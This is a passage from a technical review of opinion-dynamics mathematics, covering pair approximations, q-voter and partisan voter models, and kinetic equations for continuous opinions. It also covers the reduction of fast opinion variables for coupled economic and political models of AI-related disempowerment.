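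When each person has four contacts and $B=a=0.05$, agreement with the source settles at 67%. Two random people then disagree 44% of the time, but two people in contact disagree only 33% of the time. The equation for $c$ does not contain $\rho$, so a modeller who needs only agreement with the source does not need to track $\rho$. This simplification is specific to the voter model, where people copy each opinion in proportion to how common it is among their contacts.

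### Unequal contacts and approximate master equations

The version above is the homogeneous pair approximation, which uses the same $\rho$ for all links. Pugliese and Castellano (2009), in *Heterogeneous pair approximation for voter models on networks*, show where it fails. It predicts a very quick consensus when the average number of contacts is below two and an extremely long wait when it is just above two, but simulations on random networks show no such abrupt change.

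Pugliese and Castellano found that links of well-connected people are active more often than links of people with few contacts. They therefore track a separate density $\rho_{k,k'}$ for links between people with $k$ and $k'$ contacts. This heterogeneous pair approximation removes the false break at two contacts, and its consensus times match the simulations closely.

The correction matters more when people impose their opinion on a random contact instead of copying that contact's opinion. The homogeneous version then predicts too many active links on very unequal networks, even if nobody has fewer than three contacts. In the example where 10% of people have 40 contacts and the rest have four, it gives an active-link density of 0.48 when opinions are evenly split, while the heterogeneous equations give 0.42.

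Approximate master equations track $m$ directly. They sort people by their own opinion, their number of contacts and the number of supporters among those contacts. People move to another category when they switch opinion or when one of their contacts does. The equations are approximate because they assume that each of a person's contacts switches at an average rate that depends only on the contact's opinion and the person's. *High-accuracy approximation of binary-state dynamics on networks* (2011) extended these equations from a model of disease to two-opinion models in general, and found them more accurate than mean-field and pair approximations.

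The approximate master equations do not always improve on the pair approximation. Gleeson proves that both give the same share of adopters at all times if adoption is permanent and its rate rises linearly with the number of adopters among a person's contacts. For reversible models, the two methods agree in the long run if the model satisfies detailed balance, meaning that each change is as frequent as its reverse in the steady state. Gleeson does not list the voter model among such models, but *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation* (2026) finds that the two methods give almost identical steady states for it with four contacts per person.

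### Accuracy for the q-voter model

Nonlinear models are a harder test, because in them an error in $\rho$ also affects the average opinion. In the q-voter model with independence, a person consults $q$ different contacts and adopts their opinion only if all of them agree. With probability $p$, however, the person ignores everyone and picks an opinion at random. Jędrzejewski (2017), in *Pair approximation for the q-voter model with independence on complex networks*, derives

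$$\frac{dc}{dt}=(1-p)\big[(1-c)\,\theta_0^{\,q}-c\,\theta_1^{\,q}\big]+\frac{p}{2}(1-2c),$$

together with an equation for $\rho$. Mean-field has the same form, but with $c$ in place of $\theta_0$ and $1-c$ in place of $\theta_1$.

For panels of two to five contacts, there is a critical level of independence $p^*$. Below it, one opinion keeps a lasting majority in a large population. Above it, the population settles at an even split. The pair approximation gives

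$$\frac{1}{p^*}=1+\frac{2^{q-1}}{q-1}\,r^q,\qquad r=1+\frac{1}{\langle k\rangle-2}.$$

The pair approximation approaches mean-field, the case $r=1$, as people gain contacts. For $q=2$ and an average of ten contacts, the pair approximation gives $p^*=0.2832$. In Jędrzejewski's simulations on networks with very unequal numbers of contacts, the critical point is 0.2855, so the pair approximation's error is under 1%. Mean-field gives 1/3, which is about 17% too high.

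An error of that size can change the predicted outcome. At $p=0.3$, mean-field predicts a stable majority of about 69% to 31%, whereas the pair approximation and the simulated critical point both imply an even split. If policy follows majority opinion in a coupled model, plain mean-field would give the state a clear public mandate that would never arise in the simulation.

With panels of six or more, the change between the two regimes is abrupt. Over a range of $p$, a majority for either opinion and an even split are all stable, so the outcome depends on the starting point. The pair approximation reproduced this range well on random networks with enough contacts.

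The pair approximation fails on clustered networks, where a person's contacts often know one another. Such contacts tend to agree, which violates the independence assumption and makes unanimous panels more common. Jędrzejewski tested this on highly clustered networks that become less clustered as more links are randomly rewired. The approximation depends only on the average number of contacts, so it gave the same prediction at every level of rewiring. Simulations matched that prediction only once roughly 60% of links had been rewired.

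Pair approximation assumes little clustering, which is a serious limitation for social networks, where friends of friends are often friends. *Pair Approximation Meets Reality* (2025), which applies the method to the spread of innovations within organisations, acknowledges that highly clustered networks violate this assumption. *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions* (2026) finds errors in a model of group influence when the average number of contacts is low, and attributes them to clustering. *When heterogeneity drives hysteresis* (2025) extends the method to more than two opinions, but only for sparse networks with negligible clustering.

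Discrepancies also appear when the average number of contacts is close to $q$, where details of the rule that hardly matter in a well-connected population become important. *Ordering dynamics of nonlinear voter models* (Ramirez, Vazquez and colleagues, 2023) studies a version without independence in which someone who disagrees with $n$ of $k$ contacts switches at rate $(n/k)^q$. For whole-number $q$, this is the same as drawing $q$ contacts with replacement, so the same contact can count more than once. An older formula, which assumes $q$ different contacts, gives the density of active links as $(\langle k\rangle-2q)/(2(\langle k\rangle-q))$ when opinions are evenly split. With $q=2$ and an average of eight contacts, that is 0.33, while the equations of Ramirez and colleagues give 0.36, which agrees better with their simulations. If everyone has exactly four contacts, the older formula gives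 zero and the newer equations give 0.23.

### Fixed partisan preferences

People in the models so far differ only in their opinions and their contacts. *Partisan voter model on complex networks* (Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral, 2026) also gives each person a permanent preference for one of the two opinions, with half the population preferring each. A person who meets a contact with the other opinion adopts it with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ if they prefer it and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ if they don't.

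Active links now come in four kinds. The two people may both prefer opinion 1 or both prefer opinion 0. If their preferences differ, either both hold their preferred opinion or neither does. The pair approximation of Llabrés and colleagues tracks the density of each kind of link, along with two shares. On random networks of 10,000 people, it matched simulations very well except under very strong partisanship.

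At equal shares, the total density of active links is the same as in the ordinary voter model, however strong the partisanship. With an average of eight contacts, it is 0.43 at both $\varepsilon=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. But as $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the share of people who hold their preferred opinion rises from 50% to 75%, and the share of active links that connect two such people rises from 25% to 56%. A coupled model with $\rho$ as its only cultural variable would not capture either increase.

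Llabrés and colleagues also derive a smaller, three-variable version, which tracks only the total density of active links. It has the same steady states, so it would be enough for a society in which opinions settle long before the economy changes. It is less accurate before opinions settle. Under strong partisanship, the simulated density does not move steadily towards its final value, and only the six-variable version reproduces this well.

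Neither version covers homophily, the tendency to form links with similar people, so Llabrés and colleagues studied it by simulation. Stronger partisanship reduces the density of active links when people mostly link to others with the same preference, and increases it when they mostly link to people with the opposite preference. When segregation is almost complete, the density approaches zero even though the population remains evenly split. A modeller would therefore find high diversity across the whole population, where two random people disagree half the time, but almost none between people in contact.

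### Equations added to a coupled model

The number of equations in each approximation depends on how many distinct values the number of contacts per person takes in the network. The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) gives general formulas for this number for approximate master equations and for a pair approximation of intermediate detail. This pair approximation tracks three quantities for each number of contacts: the share of supporters, the chance that a supporter's contact is a supporter, and the chance that a non-supporter's contact is a supporter. The table compares the approximations for three networks. The count for the heterogeneous pair approximation includes a separate share of supporters for each number of contacts.

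| Approximation | Everyone has 4 contacts | 10% have 40, the rest 4 | Any number from 0 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean-field | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heterogeneous mean-field | 1 | 2 | 41 |
| Homogeneous pair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pair, by number of contacts | 3 | 6 | 121 |
| Heterogeneous pair | 2 | 5 | 861 |
| Approximate master equations | 10 | 92 | 1,722 |

A computer can easily solve 1,722 equations, but that is too many to find a tipping point by hand. The homogeneous pair approximation usually offers the best balance of accuracy and simplicity for a coupled model. It adds one equation to plain mean-field and, for the voter model, needs only the average number of contacts, though nonlinear rules can require a little more information about the network. If contacts are very unequal and the political equation needs the plain average $c$, heterogeneous mean-field with two or three groups may be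 more useful, since it tracks both $c$ and $\omega$.

None of these methods accounts for clustering or for the random fluctuations of finite populations. Starnini and colleagues note that modellers have also adapted pair approximations to networks in which people drop contacts they disagree with.

Permanent differences between people add equations faster than unequal contacts do in the homogeneous version. With $g$ groups, a detailed pair approximation like that of Llabrés and colleagues needs $g$ shares and $g^2$ densities of active links, so two groups require six equations, three require 12 and four require 20. A model in which workers, owners and officials respond differently to an AI source would thus need 12 equations for culture, in addition to those for the economy and the state.

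## Equations for the distribution of continuous opinions

The network approximations assume that each person holds one of two opinions, so the share of supporters is enough to describe the population. When opinions lie on a scale, a modeller first needs an equation for the whole distribution of opinions. Mathematicians derive one by treating conversations like collisions between gas molecules. The basic version leaves out the network and assumes that anyone can meet anyone. This simplification can give exact equations for the average opinion and the spread of opinions around it.

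### From single conversations to a distribution

In the model of Toscani (2006), in *Kinetic models of opinion formation*, opinions run from −1 to 1. When two people with opinions $w$ and $w_*$ meet, the first person's opinion becomes

$$w'=w+\gamma\,(w_*-w)+\eta\,D(w),$$

and the second person follows the same rule with the roles exchanged. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1/2, is the fraction of the gap that each person closes. The random number $\eta$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and represents whatever people pick up from elsewhere. The function $D(w)$ weakens this noise near the extremes, which helps to keep opinions on the scale.

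Let $f(w,t)$ be the density of opinions, so that $f(w,t)\,dw$ is the share of people with opinions between $w$ and $w+dw$. The Boltzmann-type equation gives the rate of change of the population average of any smooth function $\varphi(w)$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\varphi(w)f(w,t)\,dw=\Big\langle\iint\big[\varphi(w')-\varphi(w)\big]\,f(w,t)\,f(w_*,t)\,dw\,dw_*\Big\rangle.$$

Each person has one meeting per unit of time on average, and the angle brackets denote an average over the noise. Multiplying the two densities assumes that the people who meet are independent draws from the population, which is again the mean-field approximation.

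This equation is hard to solve, so Toscani takes a limit in which people meet very often but hardly change at each meeting. For small changes,

$$\varphi(w')-\varphi(w)\approx\varphi'(w)\,(w'-w)+\tfrac12\varphi''(w)\,(w'-w)^2.$$

Averaged over partners and noise, $w'-w$ equals $\gamma(m-w)$, where $m$ is now the mean opinion of the population. The average of $(w'-w)^2$ is $\sigma^2D(w)^2$ plus a term proportional to $\gamma^2$. Measuring time in units of $1/\gamma$ meetings per person divides everything by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ and $\sigma^2$ then shrink to zero while their ratio $q=\sigma^2/\gamma$ stays fixed, the $\gamma^2$ term disappears and the other two survive. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from $\varphi$ to $f$, which gives the Fokker–Planck equation

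$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big[(m-w)f\big]+\frac q2\,\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w^2}\big[D(w)^2f\big].$$

The first term is a drift towards the mean, caused by compromise. The second is diffusion, which spreads opinions out, more strongly where $D$ is larger. The ratio $q$ of noise to compromise (unrelated to the panel size in the q-voter model) is the only number from the original rule that remains. If the noise shrank faster than $\gamma$, only the drift would remain and everyone would end up at the mean, while if it shrank more slowly, only the diffusion would remain.

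Toscani proves that solutions of the Boltzmann-type equation converge to a solution of the Fokker–Planck equation as $\gamma \to 0$, at least along some sequence of values of $\gamma$. Both equations describe an infinite population, so they omit the random wandering of the mean opinion that occurs in a finite population.

### The Beta distribution and its moments

The most useful case has $D(w)=\sqrt{1-w^2}$. In the steady state, drift and diffusion balance at every opinion, so that

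$$\frac q2\,\frac{d}{dw}\big[(1-w^2)f\big]=(m-w)f.$$

The solution is a Beta distribution, stretched to cover the range from −1 to 1:

$$f_\infty(w)\;\propto\;(1+w)^{\frac{1+m}{q}-1}\,(1-w)^{\frac{1-m}{q}-1}.$$

The mean and variance do not require this solution. Setting $\varphi=w$ gives $dm/dt=0$, because compromise between two people leaves their average unchanged. Setting $\varphi=w^2$ gives an equation for the mean square $s$:

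$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2(m^2-s)+q(1-s).$$

The variance is $V=s-m^2$, so

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=q(1-m^2)-(2+q)V,\qquad V_\infty=\frac{q(1-m^2)}{2+q}.$$

These equations hold at all times and for any initial distribution. They close because the drift is linear in $w$ and $D^2$ is quadratic, so the equation for the average of $w^n$ involves no power higher than $n$. Toscani also considers $D(w)=1-w^2$, for which $D^2$ contains $w^4$ and the equation for the variance involves the fourth moment. The exact closure therefore depends on a form for the noise that is convenient but not based on data about how often people with extreme views change their minds.

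For a population with a mean of zero, the ratio $q$ determines the outcome as follows:

| $q$ | Shape of the distribution | Variance | Share of people beyond ±0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Single hump in the middle | 0.20 | 6% |
| 1 | Uniform | 0.33 | 20% |
| 4 | Concentrated at both extremes | 0.67 | 62% |

According to the formula, the density becomes infinite at both ends only if $q$ exceeds $1+|m|$, although Toscani writes that it always does. *Kinetic models for epidemic dynamics in the presence of opinion polarization* (Zanella, 2022) puts the threshold for polarization at $q=1$, which is correct when the mean $m$ is zero. With a mean of 0.2, values of $q$ between 0.8 and 1.2 make the density infinite at the positive end only.

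With the square-root form, a single meeting could also push someone near an extreme off the scale, because at a small distance $d$ from 1 the noise is proportional to about $\sqrt{2d}$, which is much larger than $d$. Toscani removes the noise in a narrow band at each end, and the band vanishes as $\gamma$ goes to zero.

Zanella tested the limit by simulating meetings among a million people, with $q$ at 0.25 and 2 and means of 0 and 0.2. The simulated distributions approached the Beta distribution as $\gamma$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Apart from the cut-off at the extremes, the Boltzmann-type equation gives the same variance equation as the Fokker–Planck equation, but with $2(1-\gamma)$ in place of 2. At $q=0.25$, the Fokker–Planck variance is therefore about 9% too low for $\gamma=0.1$ and about 0.1% too low for $\gamma=0.001$. A modeller who needs only the mean and variance can use the equation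 with $2(1-\gamma)$ and not take the limit.

### A two-variable module with a media source

Now suppose that a media source at position $\nu$ also pulls on everyone. Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, a review of models of opinion manipulation, represent direct influence as a drift proportional to the distance from the source. If $b$ is the strength of this pull relative to compromise between people, the equation becomes

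$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big[(m-w)f+b(\nu-w)f\big]+\frac q2\,\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w^2}\big[(1-w^2)f\big].$$

The new term is also linear in $w$, so the moments still close. The equation for the mean square gains the term $2b(\nu m-s)$, and subtracting the change in $m^2$ leaves

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=b(\nu-m),\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=q(1-m^2)-(2+2b+q)V.$$

These two equations are a complete cultural module. The economy and the state can act on it through the source's strength $b$ and position $\nu$, and it returns the average and spread of opinions.

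The mean always ends up at $\nu$, and $b$ determines only how quickly. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the mean stopped partway because people were stubborn about their initial opinions, but this model has no such stubbornness. Opinions can remain spread out even after the mean reaches the source's position. With $q=1$ and a source at 0 that is as influential as everyone else combined ($b=1$), the variance settles at 0.20, compared with 0.33 without the source. With $b=0.1$ it settles at 0.31. An extreme source reduces the variance much more, because there is little room on the scale beyond its position. For $\nu=0.8$ and $b=0.1$, the final variance is 0.11.

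The variance can also rise and fall during a single campaign. Suppose a population with $q=1$ has settled at a mean of −0.8, and a source with $b=0.1$ begins to pull it towards 0.8. The variance starts at 0.12, rises to 0.31 as the mean crosses zero after about seven units of time, and then falls to 0.11. Someone who tracked only the variance would see a temporary increase in diversity, but not that the mean opinion had changed sign.

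The result also depends on how the influence is applied. *Recent advances in opinion modeling* (Albi, Pareschi and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that applies the same push to everyone. In its simulation rule without noise, this brings the mean to the target but does not produce consensus, because it leaves the differences between people unchanged. For conversations between pairs, the push instead depends on the two people's average opinion. In the limit, the mean then approaches the target at rate $2b$ instead of $b$, while the variance equation stays the same.

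Albi and colleagues also derive closed equations for a source that adapts to its audience. Leaders with mean opinion $m_L$ are drawn partly towards a target $\nu$ and partly towards the mean opinion $m_F$ of their followers:

$$\frac{dm_L}{dt}=r\big[\psi(\nu-m_L)+(1-\psi)(m_F-m_L)\big],\qquad \frac{dm_F}{dt}=k\,(m_L-m_F).$$

The rates $r$ and $k$ set how quickly each group moves, and $\psi$ is the weight that leaders give to the target. As long as $\psi$ is positive, both groups end up at the target, but slowly if leaders mostly follow public opinion. With $r=k=1$ and $\psi=0.1$, the remaining distance eventually halves every 13.5 units of time.

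The module assumes that everyone hears every source, so rival outlets pull people towards the middle. With several sources, the mean settles at the average of their positions, weighted by strength, and the $b$ in the variance equation becomes the sum of their strengths. Two equally strong outlets at −0.8 and 0.8, with $b=0.5$ each and $q=1$, thus reduce the variance from 0.33 to 0.20. To represent outlets with separate audiences, the model needs people who listen selectively, and the exact closure then fails.

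### Selective listening and the loss of closure

Toscani's general rule multiplies $\gamma$ by a factor $P(|w|)$ that makes people with extreme opinions less willing to compromise. With $P=1-w^2$ and no media, the mean follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\int w^3f\,dw-m\int w^2f\,dw.$$

The mean now depends on the third moment, whose equation involves higher moments. If 20% of people are at 1 and 80% are at −0.25, the mean is initially zero. Those at 1 do not move, while the others move towards the mean, so the mean opinion starts to rise at a rate of 0.19. Unequal stubbornness had the same effect in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

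Bounded confidence affects the mean and variance differently. If people compromise only when their opinions differ by at most $\Delta$, the mean still stays constant without a media source, as in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. But the variance equation becomes

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\iint_{|w-w_*|\le\Delta}(w-w_*)^2f(w)f(w_*)\,dw\,dw_*+q\int D(w)^2f\,dw,$$

and the first integral depends on how many people are close enough to listen to one another, which the mean and variance do not reveal.

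If people also ignore a media source that is too far from their own views, the equation for the mean is no longer closed either. For example, two populations can both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, even though one consists of two equal camps at −0.5 and 0.5 and the other is spread evenly between −0.87 and 0.87. The table compares the initial effects of compromise and of a media source at 0.8 on these two populations.

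| Initial effect | Two camps | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which compromise lowers the variance, everyone listens | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, people listen within a distance of 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Rate at which the source raises the mean, everyone listens | $0.8b$ | $0.8b$ |
| The same, people listen within a distance of 0.5 | $0.15b$ | $0.07b$ |

With selective listening, the source moves the first population's mean about twice as fast as the second's. No function of the mean and variance alone can give both rates.

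The Beta distribution does not help here either. In Zanella's simulations with $\Delta=0.5$ and weak noise, initially uniform opinions formed two clusters around −0.5 and 0.5. Zanella concluded that the usual closure was unavailable and solved the equation for the full distribution instead. Albi and colleagues found three clusters with $\Delta=0.2$, which merged around the target once they added a controller that could reach everyone.

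A source that tailors its message can influence people who listen only to opinions near their own. Estrada and colleagues describe a model in which one agent presents a different opinion to each person, always close enough to that person's own for them to listen. If the penalty for deviating from its true opinion is small, the agent can gather the whole population around its target, even though people would form separate clusters without it. A model with a fixed listening range may therefore underestimate the influence of a system that writes personalised messages.

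### Selective media on graphons and real networks

Düring, Fraia and Licciardi (2026), in *From graphons to real-world networks*, study media that influence only part of the opinion scale. Following the media scholar Daniel Hallin, they assume that media neither shift opinions everyone already accepts nor reach those beyond acceptable debate. The source therefore acts only on people in a set $S$ of moderately strong opinions on either side. If compromise is mutual and the source does not push anyone up against the edge of $S$, the mean follows

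$$\frac{dm}{dt}=b\,(\nu M_S-m_S),$$

where $M_S$ is the share of people in $S$ and $m_S$ is the integral of $wf$ over $S$. Both can change whenever people enter or leave $S$.

Düring and colleagues still find an explicit steady state when all connected people compromise with each other and the model uses square-root noise. It consists of five pieces of Beta distributions, joined at the edges of $S$. The formula gives the shape of the final distribution, but it contains the final mean, which the modeller has to find separately. It also does not describe how the mean reaches that value.

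In simulations of 4,000 people with a confidence bound of 0.25, a source with limited reach left clusters near both extremes. Letting everyone compromise with everyone, or letting the source reach the whole scale, brought the population together near the source's target. In other runs with bounded confidence, a stronger source sharpened the cluster at its target but did not remove the extreme clusters. A coupled model might therefore need separate variables for the source's reach and strength.

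Düring and colleagues represent the social network by a graphon, a function $W(x,y)$ that gives the strength of interaction between people at positions $x$ and $y$ on an abstract line. The graphon replaces the list of individual links in a very large network. They compared a one-parameter graphon with two Twitter networks, one of 3,543 users discussing gun control and one of 7,902 discussing the Affordable Care Act. They estimated each user's initial opinion from the political accounts the user followed, then simulated the same rules on each real network and on the graphon.

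The final distributions almost coincided. Their Fourier distance, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.0040 for gun control and 0.0052 for the Affordable Care Act. But Düring and colleagues had chosen the graphon's parameter to minimise this distance, so the result shows a good fit rather than a successful prediction.

They conclude that the final distribution depends on the network mainly through the average strength of interaction, but their numbers do not support this well. The average strength between two random people is about 0.59 in the fitted graphon, whereas only 3.9% and 1.7% of the possible links exist in the two real networks. More likely, the initial opinions, the confidence bound and the media source, which were the same in both simulations, largely determined the outcome.

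The comparison also provides little evidence about the Fokker–Planck equation. All the simulations track individuals, and they use $D(w)=(1-w^2)^2$, for which the variance equation involves the eighth moment. Düring and colleagues prove that solutions of the Boltzmann-type equation converge exponentially to a steady state, but their proof assumes no noise and a constant mean.

Estrada and colleagues set out the steps from individuals to the Boltzmann-type equation and then to the Fokker–Planck equation. They cite a proof that simulations of pairwise meetings converge to the correct distribution as the number of simulated people grows, and they follow Toscani's argument for the second step. These results justify the equations in the limit, but the review does not measure the error for a given population size or a given $\gamma$. It also reports earlier simulations in which populations took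 much longer to reach an extreme target such as 0.95. The two-variable module misses this effect because its distance to the target shrinks at the same rate $b$ wherever the target is.

Estrada and colleagues also compare continuous models with models of two opinions. Influence on opinions, leaders or the network is easy to add to continuous models, but the results depend on where the modeller adds it and what cost it carries. Two-opinion models make probabilities simpler to calculate but cannot represent degrees of belief.

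### Closure in a coupled model

Even when everyone listens to everyone, coupling culture to another domain can prevent the equations for the mean and variance from closing. Zanella's main model combines opinions about protective behaviour with an epidemic. People with low $w$ take fewer precautions and catch the disease sooner, which removes them from the group still at risk. The mean opinion in that group then rises at a rate proportional to the variance of opinion, which in turn depends on the third moment. The same problem would arise in a model of disempowerment if, say, opponents of an AI system left a platform faster than supporters did.

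Zanella restores the closure by assuming that the variance always equals that of the Beta distribution, $q(1-m^2)/(2+q)$. In simulations, the reduced equations matched the full model when opinions settled much faster than the epidemic spread. When opinions changed slowly, the distributions were far from the Beta shape.

The reduced equations also show why such a model needs the mean as well as the spread. When the initial mean was 0.5, in favour of precautions, a large $q$ increased the number of people eventually infected. When it was −0.5, more polarization could reduce that number by moving some people to the cautious extreme.

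## Eliminating fast opinions from slow economic and political models

Zanella's reduced equations were accurate when opinions settled much faster than the epidemic spread. A model of disempowerment can use the same shortcut. If opinions about AI settle within months while automation takes decades, opinion stays close to the value it would reach if the economy stood still, so a modeller can use that value instead of a separate equation. Replacing a fast variable in this way is called adiabatic elimination.

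### Nearly decomposable systems

An early version of the idea comes from economics. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied systems whose variables fall into groups, with strong influences inside each group and weak ones between groups. The groups behave almost independently in the short run, but in the long run the system behaves like a smaller one with a single variable per group.

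In an example with two communities, each person's opinion moves towards the average of their own community at rate 1 and towards the average of the other at rate 0.01. Differences within a community halve every 0.7 units of time, but the gap between the two averages halves only every 35. After a few units of time, the two averages are enough to describe the whole population. Simon later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Complex systems* (2011), that over the long run each component depends on the others "in only an aggregate way".

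Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, brought this result to political science, with examples about arms races and votes moving between parties. They point out that the social sciences already rely on something like it, since each discipline takes the variables of the others as given. The theorem guarantees that any required accuracy short of perfection can be reached if the links between groups are weak enough, but not that the links between a real economy and a real culture are that weak. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the error for random processes to the strongest coupling between groups.

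The theorems that Fisher and Ando describe cover linear relations and one class of nonlinear systems. Many opinion models are nonlinear, but the approach can still work for them. *Mesoscopic analytical approach in a three state opinion model* (Pedraza, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which each person has a private leaning between −3 and 3. People are publicly opposed if their leaning is below −1, in favour if it is above 1, and neutral otherwise. When two people from the same camp meet, their leanings move closer together, while supporters and opponents push each other further apart. A neutral person and a partisan also move closer together, but the neutral person moves $r$ times as far.

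If $n_+$, $n_0$ and $n_-$ are the shares of supporters, neutrals and opponents, the average leanings of the three camps follow

$$\frac{dm_+}{dt}=n_--n_0,\qquad \frac{dm_0}{dt}=r\,(n_+-n_-),\qquad \frac{dm_-}{dt}=n_0-n_+.$$

Each camp's average moves at constant speed until it reaches a threshold, and then the whole camp changes its public opinion. With $r=2$, 30% neutrals, 41% supporters and 29% opponents, the neutrals become supporters at time 4.17, which leaves a polarized population. With 47% neutrals and the same 12-point lead for supporters, the supporters become neutral first, at time 3.77, and the opponents soon become neutral too. The boundary between these outcomes is at 45% neutrals according to the equations, which matched simulations of 10,000 people.

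The two timescales in this example are similar. Pedraza and colleagues estimate that the neutral camp in the polarized case needs about 3.3 units of time to gather around its average, and it changes opinion at time 4.17. The reduction still works because the spread of leanings within a camp does not affect the camp's average as long as nobody crosses a threshold. In simulations where some people crossed before the rest of their camp, the equations tracked the averages less closely but remained a reasonable approximation.

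### The elimination procedure

Let $x$ be average opinion about relying on AI, from −1 (everyone against) to 1 (everyone in favour), and let $h$ be a slowly changing economic or political pressure towards relying on it. A simple model is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+\tanh(Jx+h),\qquad \frac{dh}{dt}=G(x,h).$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is small when opinion adjusts quickly compared with $h$, and here it is not a confidence bound. $J$ is the strength of conformity, and tanh keeps opinion between −1 and 1.

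The modeller first freezes $h$ and looks for an opinion $x^*$ that no longer changes, so that $x^*=\tanh(Jx^*+h)$. If $J$ is below 1, there is exactly one for each $h$. The next step is to check that it is stable. A small deviation from $x^*$ shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{1-J(1-x^{*2})}{\varepsilon},$$

which is always positive for $J<1$. The modeller then substitutes $x^*$ into the slow equation, which leaves $dh/dt=G(x^*(h),h)$. The curve $x^*(h)$ is the slow manifold, the set of states near which the system stays once its fast variable has settled.

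Suppose that support for AI adds to the pressure with strength $g$, while the pressure fades by itself at rate $k$, so $G=gx-kh$. Near neutrality, $x^*$ is about $h/(1-J)$, and the reduced equation becomes

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\Big(\frac{g}{1-J}-k\Big)h.$$

All that remains of the opinion model is the factor $1/(1-J)$, which multiplies the feedback. With time in years, $g=0.03$ and $k=0.1$, a small pressure fades without conformity but grows by 5% a year at $J=0.8$. The full pair of equations has exactly the same tipping point, $g=k(1-J)$, for any value of $\varepsilon$. Only the growth rate differs slightly, falling to 4.7% at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

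The last step is to estimate the lag. While $h$ changes, $x$ trails behind its settled value by about

$$x^*-x\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{1-J(1-x^{*2})}\,\frac{dx^*}{dt}.$$

Conformity increases this lag by making opinion settle more slowly and making the settled value move further for a given change in $h$. Suppose $h$ rises by 0.1 a year and $\varepsilon=0.1$. As $h$ passes zero, the lag is about 0.04 at $J=0.5$. At $J=0.8$, the formula gives 0.25, while solving the equation numerically gives about 0.18. So a small $\varepsilon$ does not by itself justify eliminating opinion if conformity is close to 1.

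### Folds and sudden jumps

Stronger conformity creates a different problem, because opinion can then settle at more than one value. At $J=1.5$ and $h=0$, the stable values are 0.86 and −0.86, with an unstable equilibrium at 0 between them. Both stable values exist only while $h$ is between about −0.21 and 0.21. At each end of this range, one stable value merges with the unstable equilibrium and disappears with it, leaving only the other stable value. These mergers, called folds, occur at $x=\pm0.58$, where $1-J(1-x^2)$ is zero.

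A population that opposes AI therefore stays opposed as $h$ rises from 0 to 0.21, although its average opinion drifts from −0.86 to −0.58. Above 0.21, the opposed state disappears and opinion jumps to about 0.92. Lowering $h$ back to 0.2 does not undo the jump, because the supportive state lasts until $h$ falls below −0.21. Between the folds, the current value of $h$ does not determine $x$, so a reduced model also has to record which branch the population is on.

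Elimination fails at the fold because opinion stops being fast there. The rate at which deviations shrink falls to zero, and the lag formula gives an infinite value. With $h$ again rising by 0.1 a year and $\varepsilon=0.1$, opinion in a numerical solution crosses zero about a year after $h$ passes the fold, when $h$ is 0.31. Most of the swing then takes about half a year. A reduced model that switches branches at the fold would therefore place the change in public opinion about a year too early. In a finite population, however, random fluctuations can trigger the jump before the fold.

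### Ageing in the noisy voter model

The fast variable can also be people's memory rather than their opinions. Peralta, Khalil and Toral (2019), in *Reduction from non-Markovian to Markovian dynamics*, eliminated memory from a noisy voter model with ageing. When a person updates, they pick an opinion at random with probability $a$. Otherwise, they may copy someone else, and are less likely to do so the longer they have held their current opinion. In one version, this copying probability is $1/(i+1)$ for someone who has kept their opinion through $i$ updates.

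The share of supporters, $x$, is then not enough to predict what happens next, because recent converts switch more easily than people with long-held views. An exact description has to count the people holding each opinion at every age, where age means the time since they last changed opinion.

To eliminate the ages, Peralta and colleagues hold $x$ fixed, let the ages settle and average the switching rates over them. For the version above, this gives

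$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(1-x)\Big(\frac a2\Big)^{1-\kappa x}-x\Big(\frac a2\Big)^{1-\kappa(1-x)},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1-a}{1-a/2}.$$

The memory has gone, but switching rates that were linear in $x$ are now nonlinear. Setting the equation to zero and writing $m=2x-1$ turns it into $m=\tanh(Jm)$ with

$$J=\frac{1-a}{2-a}\,\ln\frac2a,$$

which is the settled-opinion equation from the previous example without outside pressure. $J$ exceeds 1 when $a$ is below about 0.208, so one opinion can then keep a lasting majority. At $a=0.1$, the majority is 91%. Without ageing, a large population with the same $a$ would settle at an even split.

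These steady states are exact for a very large population in which everyone can meet everyone, but the predicted speed is much less reliable. If people copy with probability $1/(i+2)$, the critical value of $a$ is 0.0756, and near it the reduced equation predicts that opinion changes about three times too fast. Opinion changes slowly there only because the numbers of people switching in each direction almost cancel, so even a small lag in the ages has a large effect on the difference between those numbers. Peralta and colleagues calculated a correction factor of 0.316, and the corrected equation agreed with a simulation of 100,000 people. The size of fluctuations near the critical point matched simulations even without the correction. A coupled model that used the uncorrected equation could therefore locate the tipping point correctly but be wrong about when it is reached.

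They also estimated that ages settle in about $2/a$ updates per person, which is faster than opinion settles if $a$ is above roughly 0.045. The margin is often modest. Their formulas give about 20 updates for ages and 110 for opinion at $a=0.1$, but 10 and 22 at $a=0.2$. The method generally fails without spontaneous switching, because once everyone agrees, $x$ stays constant while ages keep rising forever, so there is no settled distribution to substitute. In such cases a modeller may need to keep memory terms, which can be estimated from simulation data.

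### Slow values and fast markets

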